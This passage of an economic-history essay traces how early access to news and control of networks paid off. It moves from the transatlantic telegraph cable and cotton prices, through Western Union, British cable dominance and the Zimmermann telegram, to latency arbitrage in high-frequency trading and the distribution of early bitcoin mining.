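The average price gap fell by 35 per cent and its variance by 93 per cent. These falls may instead reflect trade settling down after the American Civil War, which had ended only in April 1865. Overend Gurney, a London discount house, had also collapsed in May 1866, and Herger notes that an earlier researcher thought these two events might explain why share prices in London and New York converged after the cable.

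For cotton, Steinwender has a good answer. Before the cable, news came by steamship, and the weather made some ships much slower than others. For each extra day in the age of the latest news, the gap between the two prices varied 23 per cent more. The gap also varied more when the new cable broke down for a few days. The end of a war cannot explain why these changes followed the weather and the cable's failures.

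Cotton took about as long to cross the ocean as the mail. Before the transatlantic cable, a merchant buying in New York therefore had to guess from ten-day-old news what price his cotton would fetch when it reached Liverpool, and he often sent too much or too little. Steinwender estimates that the efficiency gain from the cable was worth about 8 per cent of the annual value of American cotton exports, similar to abolishing a 7 per cent tariff.

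About three quarters of this gain came from steadier price gaps, and the rest from more trade. Steadier gaps reduce the total loss because a wider gap means both more cotton in the wrong place and a bigger loss on each bale, so the loss grows with the square of the gap. If better news could have removed a gap of 2 pence every day, the daily loss is proportional to 2 × 2 = 4. If the gap is instead zero one day and 4 pence the next, the average gap is still 2 pence, but the average loss is proportional to (0 + 16) / 2 = 8.

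### What happened to merchants who had lived on early news

The cable's first tariff was £20 for a message of up to 20 words, several months' wages for a labourer. A merchant who made his living by hearing Liverpool prices first might have expected the cable to ruin him, or to make him rich if he could afford it and his rivals could not.

Neither seems to have happened in the cotton trade, at least not quickly. Most merchants could not pay for a cable, but the exchanges in New York and Liverpool had newsrooms where they could read the latest Reuters telegrams, including cotton prices, for free. The trade also stayed about as competitive as before. Steinwender calculates an index of concentration that is 1 when a single firm has all the business and 0.05 when twenty equal firms share it. For cotton merchants, it was around 0.05 both before and after the cable.

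The bigger changes came later, once news travelled faster than ships and a merchant could sell cotton while it was still at sea. Transatlantic futures trading, in which people agree on a price now for cotton to be delivered later, began in about 1868 and became a large business on the exchanges in the 1870s. Importers had earned part of their profit by bearing the risk that prices would fall during the voyage, and they could now pass that risk to others. But their customers could also do without them more easily. In Liverpool, brokers began to import cotton themselves, and the old division between brokers and merchants broke down.

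So the main winners were probably not the people who had the news first. Some of the 8 per cent gain must have gone to American growers and British mills, which got steadier prices, though Steinwender does not say how they and the merchants shared it.

Field concludes, much as Hirshleifer did about private forecasts, that fast market news was worth far more to the first traders who got it than to society. But Field is mostly writing about stock and commodity quotations, like those in Bordeaux or in today's races for speed in financial markets. In the cotton trade, fresher news also changed how much cotton people shipped, as a timely weather forecast can change what farmers plant.

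### Why the telegraph suited large firms

The economic historian Richard DuBoff argued in the early 1980s that the American telegraph widened markets but also helped large firms grow larger. A buyer in one city could compare prices in several others, and local dealers lost the protection that slow news had given them. Large firms benefited because their head offices could now give orders to distant branches and keep track of them from day to day, in private.

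Some of the best support for this comes from Field, who was asking a different question. He thinks the telegraph added most to long-run growth through messages that interested only one or two firms. Railways are his main example. When trains run in both directions on a single track, somebody has to know where they all are. The telegraph made this easier, so American railways could mostly use one track instead of two. Together with faster turnover of stock in other trades, this saved hundreds of millions of dollars in equipment and buildings.

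Railways used the telegraph to direct trains. A small shop could buy telegrams at the same price but had no comparable use for them. Gustavus Swift's firm slaughtered cattle in Chicago and sent the beef in refrigerated wagons to branches in eastern cities, which telegraphed their orders. A local butcher had little use for such a system. The gap was in the quality of adoption, and cheaper telegrams did not close it, because the large firm's advantage lay in having branches to connect.

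It is hard to tell from the history of the telegraph alone whether these firms won because they were more efficient or because they had more power, since railways spread at the same time and also favoured size. Field contrasts DuBoff with the business historian Alfred Chandler, who credited the telegraph with making big companies possible and thought that such companies did useful work as well as making money. Swift's beef was cheaper, but by the 1880s the big Chicago packers were also agreeing among themselves on how much to ship, which is also easier by telegraph.

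### Western Union and the Associated Press

Western Union came to own most of the American telegraph wires mainly by buying its rivals. It took over its last two large competitors in 1866 and then carried about 90% of the country's telegrams.

Western Union's most important customer was the Associated Press. New York newspapers had formed it in the 1840s to share the cost of telegraphed news, and it sold the same reports to papers elsewhere. In 1867 the Associated Press agreed to use only Western Union's lines and not to support rival telegraph companies. In return, Western Union gave it low rates and stayed out of the news business.

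The contract effectively shut out competitors to both Western Union and the Associated Press. A new news agency had to pay Western Union's ordinary rates, and a new telegraph company could not win the business of the Associated Press, the best customer in the country. Editors also had a reason not to complain, since a newspaper that lost its Associated Press membership could hardly fill its pages with distant news. The newspapers that could afford the telegraph in the 1840s had taken an early lead in using it. By the 1870s they no longer needed to be faster than anyone else, because the contract protected them from competitors.

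### The telegrams of 1876

The alliance became a political issue after the presidential election of 1876. The Democrat, Samuel Tilden, won the popular vote but was one electoral vote short of victory. Both parties claimed the remaining 20 electoral votes, 19 of them from three southern states. In early 1877 a special commission voted eight to seven, along party lines, to give all 20 to the Republican, Rutherford Hayes.

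William Henry Smith, who ran the western branch of the Associated Press, was an old friend of Hayes and had worked to get him nominated. William Orton, the president of Western Union, was also a Republican. Democrats complained of the "Hayessociated Press". Tim Wu's *The Master Switch* (2010) repeats the more serious charge that Western Union let Hayes's side read the Democrats' telegrams while the result was still in dispute.

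Smith almost certainly used his position to help Hayes, but it is much less certain that Western Union gave away private messages. Orton and Smith had the motive and the means, but the best-documented leak began when committees in Congress demanded the telegrams that both parties had sent during the dispute. Western Union resisted at first, then handed over about 30,000 of them to a Republican-controlled Senate committee. The company later got them back and burned them, but somebody had kept several hundred, mostly from Democrats. These reached the *New York Tribune*, a Republican newspaper, whose staff broke the ciphers. In October 1878 the paper published messages in which Tilden's associates discussed buying electoral votes.

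So Republicans did get hold of Democratic telegrams, but through a Senate committee. Some may have seen them before the commission voted, though the most important messages were in cipher. A famous piece of intelligence from election night came without spying, when a senior Democrat telegraphed the *New York Times* to ask how many electoral votes it thought Tilden had. The editors concluded that the Democrats were unsure of the result, and Republican leaders then telegraphed their allies in the South to hold on to the disputed states.

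It is also doubtful that stolen telegrams decided the outcome. Republican officials controlled the counting in the three southern states, and the commission had one more Republican than Democrat. Friendly news coverage over many months may have helped Hayes more than any secret information. But the episode showed how much depended on the good faith of one company, which kept copies of everyone's messages when senders had no other telegraph service to use.

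### Regulation in America, purchase in Britain

An 1866 law let telegraph companies build along public roads, and in exchange the government could buy them out after five years at a price set by independent valuers. Over the next few decades, members of Congress introduced dozens of bills to buy the telegraph lines, build a government telegraph, or charter a company that would compete with Western Union through the post offices, but none passed.

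The company lobbied hard. It gave politicians passes to send telegrams for free, and Orton told shareholders that these had saved the company many times what they cost. Newspapers in the Associated Press stood to lose their cheap rates. But opponents also had a respectable argument. The party in power then filled the post offices with its supporters, and people who disliked Orton being able to read their telegrams might have objected even more to a party postmaster reading them. Congress did not put the telegraph companies under a federal regulator until 1910.

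Britain nationalised its inland telegraph. A law of 1868 authorised the purchase of the companies and another in 1869 gave the state a monopoly, according to an 1873 survey of telegraph laws by the ITU, the international telegraph union. The Post Office took over in early 1870. Merchants had complained for years that the companies charged too much and neglected small towns. Newspaper editors disliked buying all their telegraphed news from the same companies, and in 1868 they set up their own agency, the Press Association.

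The Post Office charged one shilling for 20 words to anywhere in the country, and the number of messages more than doubled within about five years. This helped late adopters, especially in places the companies had not thought worth connecting. But it was expensive for taxpayers, because the government had bought the companies for 20 times their annual profit and the service soon ran at a loss. The economist William Stanley Jevons had supported the purchase but regretted it by 1875. The shareholders did best. They got a generous price for a monopoly they might otherwise have lost to regulation, and many put the money into submarine cables.

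### Western Union and the telephone

A better technology, the telephone, finally weakened Western Union. In 1877, a year after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, Western Union started its own telephone business with equipment designed by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray. It had far more money than Bell's backers and already had wires and offices in most cities. Bell's company sued over the patents, and the two settled in November 1879. Western Union left the telephone business and sold its telephone network to Bell's company in return for a fifth of telephone rental income for 17 years.

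The settlement looked less foolish then than it does now, because early telephones worked only over short distances, while Western Union's profits came from long-distance messages. Its managers were also busy fighting off the financier Jay Gould, who built rival telegraph lines, sold them to it and took control of Western Union in 1881.

Western Union declined slowly. A telephone line connected New York with Chicago in 1892 and with San Francisco in 1915, and Western Union sent more telegrams in the 1920s than it had in the 1870s. But it had lost its place as the country's main communications company. In 1909 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, which had grown out of Bell's firm, bought control of Western Union, and gave up the shares four years later only under government pressure. Western Union had dominated American communications for a little over 40 years.

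### Britain and the world's cables

British firms had a longer lead at sea. According to the historian Daniel Headrick, they owned about two thirds of the world's submarine cables by length in 1892 and 56.2 per cent in 1908. They also made most of the cable and had most of the ships that could lay and repair it. *Digital Chokepoints* (Porcellacchia, Trebesch and Wache, 2026) estimates that more than half of international telegraph traffic once passed through British-controlled cables. Even a message between two foreign countries often went through a British station, where officials could delay or read it.

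For a long time this seemed to be simply a business, but that changed in 1898 and 1899. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States cut or censored every cable between Spain and Cuba. When French and British expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda on the upper Nile that same year, the French government depended on British-controlled lines for its first news of the confrontation. In 1899, at the start of the Boer War, Britain censored cables to southern and eastern Africa that other countries used to reach their own colonies.

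Other governments reacted by paying for cables of their own. A resolution in the French parliament called for independent national telegraph links. Germany, which had laid almost no submarine cable before 1899, supported a company that opened a line from Emden to New York in 1900. In the United States, President McKinley wanted full American control of the cables to the new Pacific territories. Much of the new French, German and American cable followed routes where Britain was already dominant, which suggests that these governments wanted independence more than extra capacity.

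Porcellacchia and colleagues test this idea on cables from 1850 to 2025. When threats between states rose by one standard deviation, countries on good terms with the leading cable power (Britain, then the United States from 1939) built about 47 per cent more, and countries on bad terms about 122 per cent more. These are correlations over a very long period, so they do not prove what motivated the Kaiser's ministers, but the ministers did write in their letters about freeing Germany from dependence on Britain.

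Britain also worried that some of its messages to the colonies crossed foreign soil. It therefore completed the All Red Line in 1902, with help from Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The line, named after the colour of the Empire on British maps, circled the world and touched land only in British territory. Its last and longest piece ran under the Pacific from Canada to Australia and New Zealand, a route that private companies had not thought profitable. In 1911 a defence committee calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain.

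### August 1914 and the Zimmermann telegram

Subsidies could not remove the main weakness of Germany's new cables, which ran from Emden to the Atlantic through the English Channel. On the morning of 5 August 1914, a few hours after declaring war, Britain sent a ship to haul them up and cut them. It later also cut the connections Germany had tried to use instead. Porcellacchia and colleagues calculate how much damage the loss of each cable would have done to the network, and find that this predicts fairly well which cables the navies targeted.

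From then on, most German messages to other continents had to go by radio, which anyone could pick up, or over cables that others controlled. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, wanted to offer Mexico an alliance against the United States, with Texas, New Mexico and Arizona as the reward. The American government had been letting German diplomats use its cable for talks about peace, and Zimmermann sent his coded offer over that cable, which ran through Britain. The German embassy in Washington then forwarded the offer to Mexico City by Western Union.

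British naval codebreakers copied the telegram and soon read part of it, but using it openly would have revealed that they read American diplomatic traffic. They obtained the copy sent to Mexico, which let them pretend the leak had happened there. American newspapers printed the text on 1 March, and two days later Zimmermann confirmed it was real. The United States declared war on 6 April.

The United States might well have entered the war without the telegram. Germany had begun sinking merchant ships without warning on 1 February, President Wilson had broken off relations two days later, and American ships were sunk in March. Porcellacchia and colleagues say only that the telegram reportedly sped up the decision. Britain also could not have read the coded telegram by controlling the cable alone. Its codebreakers needed captured German codebooks and people who could reconstruct the parts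 of the code they were missing.

### Using the wires and owning them

By 1914, British merchants had no head start over German ones in using the telegraph. A trader in Hamburg could send a telegram to New York on the same day as a trader in London, for much the same price. An advantage based on early use would have disappeared decades before the war. Britain still had an advantage because it owned cables and the ships that laid them, and because it lay beside other countries' routes to the Atlantic.

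Early users of the telegraph usually gained only while others were slower, which was about two years for the Blancs and five for the broker in Philadelphia. Newspapers in the Associated Press kept their advantage longer, but only after they had tied themselves to the company that owned the wires. The main exception was large firms such as Swift's, which owned no telegraph network but benefited from the telegraph for decades because they used it to build something rivals could not get just by paying to send telegrams.

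Cable owners also struggled at times, because they could keep charging high prices only where nobody could build a second line, and across the Atlantic somebody always could. Sending a word across the Atlantic cost £1 in 1866. The cable companies tried to keep prices up by merging and sharing their income, but the high charges attracted competitors. In 1884 the silver-mine owner John Mackay and the newspaper publisher James Gordon Bennett, whose *New York Herald* spent heavily on cable messages, opened their own line. A price war followed, and by 1888 the usual rate was one shilling a word, a twentieth of the 1866 price.

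Governments were in a stronger position than the companies. Mackay could break the cable companies' hold on prices by laying one more cable, but Germany laid several and still lost its connections within hours of the start of the war. Economists and historians offer other, differing reasons why control of a network can outlast any advantage in speed.

Radio eventually bypassed the chokepoint. Guglielmo Marconi sent a signal across the Atlantic in 1901, and during the war a powerful station at Nauen, near Berlin, kept Germany in touch with the United States after it lost its cables. At first radio was a poor substitute for cable, because the transmitters were huge and expensive and British listeners could write down every word. Britain and its allies also captured the stations in Germany's colonies or forced their destruction. In 1918 cables still carried most of the world's long-distance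 messages.

In the 1920s, engineers found that short radio waves could reach the other side of the world with much less power. A country could now send messages to its colonies or customers without using a cable or passing through a British station. From 1926, British short-wave services were so much cheaper that they took a large part of the cable companies' traffic. In 1929 the British government arranged a merger of the country's overseas cable and radio businesses, largely to keep the cables in operation.

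## Algorithmic trading, 1980s to 2026

In the early 1980s most share trades took place between people, on an exchange floor or by telephone. Thomas Peterffy, who ran a small options firm in New York, was one of the first to automate trading completely. In 1987 his staff connected a computer to the terminal that showed prices and took orders for Nasdaq, an electronic share market. Nasdaq objected that traders had to type their orders on the keyboard, so the staff built a machine that read the screen with a camera and pressed the keys with rubber fingers.

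Share prices crashed in October 1987, and many Nasdaq dealers stopped answering their telephones. Nasdaq then made them accept small orders automatically, at the prices they had on the screen. Some day traders noticed that a few dealers were slow to update their prices when the market moved. The day traders, whom dealers called bandits, bought from the slow dealers at the old price and sold a few minutes later at the new one. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers make thousands of short-lived trades a day, later did much the same thing in thousandths of a second.

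### How to profit from an old price

Most exchanges now keep an electronic order book, a list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices, for each security. An offer stays on the list until its owner cancels it or somebody accepts it. When a matching order arrives, the exchange's computer carries out the trade immediately, taking the best price first and, among offers at the same price, the oldest. It handles orders and cancellations one at a time, in the order they arrive.

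Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that offer both to buy and to sell the same security and earn the spread, the gap between their two prices. They must update their offers as news arrives. An offer that does not yet reflect the latest news is a stale quote. Latency arbitrage, or sniping, is trading against a stale quote before its owner can update it.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2013) gives an example from 9 August 2011 involving two securities that follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies: a futures contract that trades in Chicago, and SPY, a fund that trades in New York at a price of about a tenth of the index. At 1:51:39.590 pm, the futures price had just jumped by about 2.5 index points, but the price of SPY had not yet moved.

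The jump meant that each SPY share was now worth about 25 cents more than its quoted price. The futures contract pays $50 per index point, so one contract gains or loses as much as 500 SPY shares. The trade works like this:

1. A fast trader sells one futures contract at the new price and sends an order to buy 500 SPY shares at the old one.
2. The market maker who is offering those shares sees the same jump and sends a message to cancel the offer.
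3. If the trader's order arrives first, the trade goes through. If the cancellation arrives first, the trader gets only a notice that the order failed.
4. Once SPY catches up, the trader sells the shares and buys back the contract, for a gain of 500 × $0.25 = $125, minus trading costs.

That was an unusually large jump. The median opportunity was worth about 0.08 index points, or $4 for a trade of this size, but about a thousand arose each day in this one pair of securities. Budish and colleagues estimate that together they were worth about $75 million a year.

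### Why competition did not remove the prize

Firms spent heavily to be first. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York at an estimated cost of $300 million. The cable cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds to 13, but by 2013 microwave links had cut it to 8.5. Spread Networks was sold for $127 million a few years later. Like the Atlantic cable companies before it, it had owned a chokepoint only until somebody built a faster route.

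As firms got faster, opportunities disappeared sooner. Budish and colleagues find that the median opportunity in this pair lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profit per opportunity hardly changed. The number of opportunities rose and fell mostly with price volatility.

High profits normally attract rivals who offer customers a better price, but snipers can compete only on speed because the stale quote fixes the price. Even if all the firms were equally fast, the exchange would process one firm's message first, and that firm would take the whole gain. Budish and colleagues call this the logical extreme of Hirshleifer's foreknowledge, because the winner profits from news that its rivals learned at the same moment.

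A market maker can buy fast equipment too, but it is outnumbered. If seven equally fast firms see the news and one of them owns the stale quote, that firm has only a one-in-seven chance of cancelling in time, so it charges a wider spread to cover its losses. In Budish and colleagues' model, investors pay for all the money that firms spend on speed. The firms would be better off if none of them bought faster equipment, but if only one firm did not buy it, that firm would lose the races.

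### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Latency arbitrage is hard to measure across a whole market because orders that arrive too late never change the order book, so ordinary trading records omit them. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, avoided this problem by using data that Britain's financial regulator had obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained every message to and from traders in 350 large companies' shares over 43 days in 2015, including notices that their orders had arrived too late.

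The study counts a race when at least two participants go for the same quote at almost the same time, and at least one succeeds and one fails. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), in which light travels two or three kilometres. In about 4 per cent of races, the first message to arrive lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

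A share's races took up less than a twentieth of a second per day in total, but they accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume. Six firms had 82 per cent of the wins and 87 per cent of the losses, so hardly any other firms were competing. The contest formula would need an enormous value of m to describe a prize that depends on a few microseconds.

The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues added up the races and applied the London rate to trading elsewhere, which gave an estimate of about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The estimate is rough because other markets have different rules and some have many more exchanges trading the same shares. It also leaves out currencies, bonds and futures.

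### Who paid

The direct losers were the traders who had posted the stale quotes. Firms outside the top six supplied 58 per cent of the liquidity taken in races but took only about 20 per cent of it. Four of the top six specialised in sniping, taking 57 per cent of the liquidity and supplying 11 per cent. The other two often acted as market makers. Their fast equipment helped them snipe other traders' quotes more than it protected their own, since sniping cost them nearly as much per pound traded as it cost slower firms.

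Market makers recover these losses from everyone who trades with them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the cost at 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the value traded outside races. That is about 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase, but a fund that trades £10 billion a year would pay about £530,000. They calculate that investors' cost of trading against market makers' quotes would be 17 per cent lower without latency arbitrage.

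### What speed was worth to a firm

Matthew Baron, Jonathan Brogaard, Björn Hagströmer and Andrei Kirilenko compared high-frequency firms in Sweden in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2019). Firms that were faster than their rivals earned more, and a firm's results improved when new equipment moved it up the speed ranking. New entrants tended to be slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market. A firm with very fast equipment could still gain little from it if its rivals' equipment was slightly faster.

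An earlier version of the study, which used data on S&P 500 futures, put the median firm's Sharpe ratio at about 4.3. The Sharpe ratio is a trader's average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the return varies. The American stock market's ratio has been roughly 0.4 over the long run. If returns follow a bell curve, a firm with a ratio of 4.3 would earn less than the safe investment in about one month in nine, while the stock market would do so in nearly half of all months.

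Virtu, one of the largest of these firms, disclosed that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. According to Aquilina and colleagues, its chief executive said that only 51 or 52 per cent of its trades were profitable. A small edge on each trade almost always adds up to a daily profit if a firm makes enough trades.

Early leaders could still lose most of their profit. Getco, one of the first big high-frequency trading firms, was founded in Chicago in 1999. Its profit fell from $163 million in 2011 to $16 million in 2012. The consultancy TABB Group estimated that high-frequency firms' revenue from trading American shares fell from about $7 billion in 2009 to just over $1 billion by the mid-2010s. This decline is compatible with a constant profit per sniping opportunity, because calmer markets offered fewer opportunities and much of the revenue came from ordinary market making,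 where rivals can compete on price.

### Cheaper trading for everyone else

Investors gained a lot from the switch to computers. Trading costs fell substantially, although Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before traders were competing over microseconds. Some of the fall had other causes. In 2001, for example, American exchanges began quoting prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar, which allowed much narrower spreads.

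Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld tried to isolate the effect of algorithms in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2011). In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange began to update its quotes automatically, starting with some shares and adding the others over several months, so algorithmic trading became easier at different times for different shares. As algorithmic trading increased, spreads on large companies' shares narrowed. Budish and colleagues do not dispute that trading got cheaper, but they argue that it could be cheaper still.

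The evidence is mixed on whether having more high-frequency firms improves a market. Brogaard and Corey Garriott studied Alpha, a new Canadian exchange that 11 such firms joined over four years, and found that other traders' costs fell as the firms arrived, as we would expect if newcomers force incumbents to offer better prices. But Johannes Breckenfelder found that when high-frequency firms competed in the same Swedish shares, they speculated more, spreads widened and prices became more volatile. The effect may depend on whether the newcomers mostly make markets or mostly snipe.

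### Crashes and self-inflicted losses

At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the market's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. According to the regulators' report, in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

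The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9 per cent, and recovered most of it within half an hour. Futures stopped falling after the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Many market makers in individual shares had withdrawn by then, and a few shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from normal, but someone who had sold at half the normal price got nothing back.

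Kirilenko and three co-authors found that high-frequency traders in futures behaved during the Flash Crash much as they had in the days before. These traders probably did not start the crash, but they did not hold enough contracts for long enough to stop it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists disagree about how much the orders contributed to the crash.

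A software error at Knight Capital, a market maker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, mostly hurt Knight itself. On 1 August 2012 the firm started using new software on its eight servers, but a technician had forgotten to install it on one. Customers' orders set off an old, unused program on that server, which kept sending out more orders because it did not register when the originals had been filled. In about 45 minutes Knight made four million trades and lost more than $460 million. It survived only because other firms put in money, and Getco took it over the following year. Budish and colleagues suggest that racing for speed makes such errors more likely, because checking software takes time.

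Jane Street, a New York trading firm, reportedly lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, attributes the loss to the firm's stake in Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet on AI companies. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, report that the stake accounted for only part of the loss and that wrong bets on Asian shares added to it. Jane Street said the fall in its value left the stake flat for the year, so at least some of the July loss reversed gains from earlier in 2026.

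Jane Street's loss came more from investing than from fast trading. The firm had still taken in more than $40 billion in the year to mid-August, and a partner wrote in an internal note that its short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever".

### How much of the money came from speed

Trading firms' revenues in 2026 were far larger than any estimate of the latency arbitrage prize.

| Firm | Trading revenue in 2026 | Period | Earlier revenue |
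|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | over $40 billion | to mid-August | $39.6 billion in all of 2025 |
| Hudson River Trading | $17.8 billion | January to June | less than half as much in the same months of 2025 |
| Citadel Securities | over $15 billion | January to September | $12.2 billion in all of 2025 |

The 2025 figures come from Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) and *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026). Those for Hudson River come from Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading reports record Q1 revenue* (2026) and *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*. *Sing Tao Daily* (2026) gives the nine-month figure for Citadel Securities. Most of these numbers come from unnamed people who had seen the results.

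The best breakdown is for 2025, when trading firms other than banks took in an estimated $114 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026). About three quarters of it, $84.3 billion, came from trading and investing their own capital, and $30.2 billion came from market making. Some of the $84.3 billion was a rise in the value of stakes in private companies. Jane Street, for example, was an early investor in Anthropic.

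Neither category isolates speed. A market maker needs to be fast to avoid sniping, and a firm trading its own capital can hold a position for a millisecond or a year. But even if latency arbitrage in shares had doubled from the $5 billion that Aquilina and colleagues estimated, it would have been less than a tenth of the 2025 total.

The year's market conditions also suited market makers. They do well when prices swing back and forth without going far in either direction, because they end up buying in the dips and selling in the rallies (Davies, 2026, *Traders who got $2m in 2025 are doing even better in 2026*). Algorithmic hedge funds had a poor year, although they hire the same kinds of mathematicians and programmers. This suggests that talent and fast computers do not fully explain the market makers' profits.

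Access to customers probably helped the big trading firms. Citadel Securities handles more than a third of the share trades of American retail investors, whose brokers send it their orders, often in return for payment. These investors seldom have information that prices don't already reflect, so trading with them is fairly safe. The big trading firms also gained business after the 2008 financial crisis, when new rules limited the risks banks could take.

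Hudson River shows how a firm can turn a lead in speed into a large pool of capital. It began in high-frequency trading, then added strategies that hold positions for longer, and by March 2026 it was trading with about $20 billion of capital. A rival that matched its computers could still lack that capital. However, Hudson River is one of the survivors, and Getco's early lead in high-frequency trading did not last.

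### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues propose ending the race by changing how exchanges match orders. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as one second, and carries out all trades at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a market maker benefits only if news arrives in the last moment before the auction. With a one-second interval, the advantage is worth a thousandth of what it is worth in a continuous market.

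Traders who see the same news also have to outbid each other. In the August 2011 example, several firms would have wanted to buy SPY shares at the old price. Their bids would have pushed the price up towards its new value, so most of the 25 cents would have gone to the seller.

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which the exchange delays some or all incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds, so that it can update certain orders that follow the market price before a sniper can trade against them. It won approval as a full exchange in 2016 but has attracted only a few per cent of American share trading. Other designs delay only orders that would trade against an existing quote, which gives the trader who posted the quote time to cancel it. In 2020 American regulators rejected such a plan from the exchange company Cboe, partly because they thought it discriminated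 unfairly between traders. Some futures, options and currency markets have adopted delays.

Batch auctions have spread even less. Cboe runs them alongside continuous trading in Europe and the United States, but they handle a small share of total trading. Taiwan's stock exchange used to match orders in batches every few seconds but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Exchanges have a reason to keep the current system, because they sell fast data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. In a later paper with Robin Lee, Budish and Shim argue that an exchange that switched to batch auctions could win customers at first, but that its rivals could then copy it and all the exchanges would lose the income from selling speed.

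## Cryptocurrency, 2009 to 2026

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, began operating on 3 January 2009. Its inventor, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, wanted to let people pay each other over the internet without a bank. Bitcoin's users share a public record of every payment, called the blockchain. It lists coins by address, and whoever has the secret key to an address can send its coins to any other address.

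Most people who did well out of bitcoin simply owned it while the price rose. A coin was worth nothing at launch, $1 in February 2011 and more than $100,000 in December 2024. Early owners got rich because other people took it up, not because owning a coin let them print faster or hear prices sooner. In the cotton trade, by contrast, a merchant with early news from Liverpool lost his advantage once other merchants had the news too.

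### A shrinking reward

Computers called miners add a new block of payments to the blockchain about every ten minutes. They compete by guessing. Each miner combines the latest payments with an arbitrary number, runs the result through a formula with an unpredictable output, and tries again with another number until the output falls below a target. The first to succeed adds the block and receives newly created coins. The software resets the target about every two weeks, so blocks keep coming at the same rate however many machines are guessing.

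A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power, as in the contest formula with m = 1. The total prize does not grow when more people compete for it. In 2009 the network paid out about 7,200 coins a day (144 blocks of 50 coins each). Anyone with 1 per cent of the network's computing power got about 72 coins a day, and an ordinary home computer could supply more than 1 per cent.

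The reward also halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years.

| Period | New coins per block | Coins issued in the period | Share of all future bitcoin issued by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 to November 2012 | 50 | 10.5 million | 50% |
| November 2012 to July 2016 | 25 | 5.25 million | 75% |
| July 2016 to May 2020 | 12.5 | 2.63 million | 87.5% |
| May 2020 to April 2024 | 6.25 | 1.31 million | 93.8% |
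| April 2024 to about 2028 | 3.125 | 0.66 million | 96.9% |

Half of all the bitcoin that will ever exist went to people who mined in the first four years. In 2026, supplying 1 per cent of the network's computing power earns about 4.5 coins a day and takes warehouses full of specialised machines.

### Sixty-four miners

It is hard to say how many people shared the early coins, because the blockchain shows addresses instead of names and anyone can create any number of them. One earlier estimate was that about 75,000 people were taking part by February 2011. *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization* (Blackburn, Huber and colleagues, 2022) found that a far smaller group had done most of the mining.

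Their best clue was a counter that the early mining software stored in each block. It started at zero when someone started the program and rose by one with every new block on the network. On a graph, the blocks from one computer lie along a line, and a computer started at another time produces a different line. Miners also often moved coins from many addresses into one later, which suggested that those addresses belonged to the same person.

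To test the method, Blackburn and colleagues collected forum posts in which people had identified their own addresses. The method correctly matched 2,978 of 2,982 pairs of addresses with the same owner, and correctly separated 13,221 of 13,308 pairs with different owners. These results may overstate its accuracy for other users, because people who post their addresses in public may be careless in other ways that make them easier to trace.

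Between Bitcoin's launch and the day its price reached $1, 64 miners produced about 2.68 million coins, which was about half of the bitcoin issued by then and 12.7 per cent of all there will ever be. The largest miner, whom Blackburn and colleagues identify as Nakamoto, had 1.1 million coins, and the second largest had 188,150.

The second-largest miner was among the first to use graphics processors, which guess much faster than ordinary ones. This lead in capability was so large that during five six-hour periods in October 2010 the miner could have rewritten recent payments and spent the same coins twice. Another 27 miners, besides Nakamoto, had similar chances at some point. Blackburn and colleagues find no sign that any of them took advantage, and attribute this to altruism. But fraud would have damaged confidence in bitcoin, and a miner with many coins had a selfish reason to avoid that.

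### Who owned bitcoin in 2020

Many early miners sold or spent their coins, so they did not necessarily stay rich. In May 2010 the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas. *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2022) examined who owned bitcoins at the end of 2020.

At that point 2,258 addresses each held at least 1,000 bitcoins, and together they held almost half of the total. Many belonged to exchanges, companies that let customers trade coins and often store the coins for them. Makarov and Schoar traced where each address got its coins and judged that 1,154 belonged to such intermediaries and 1,013 to individual investors.

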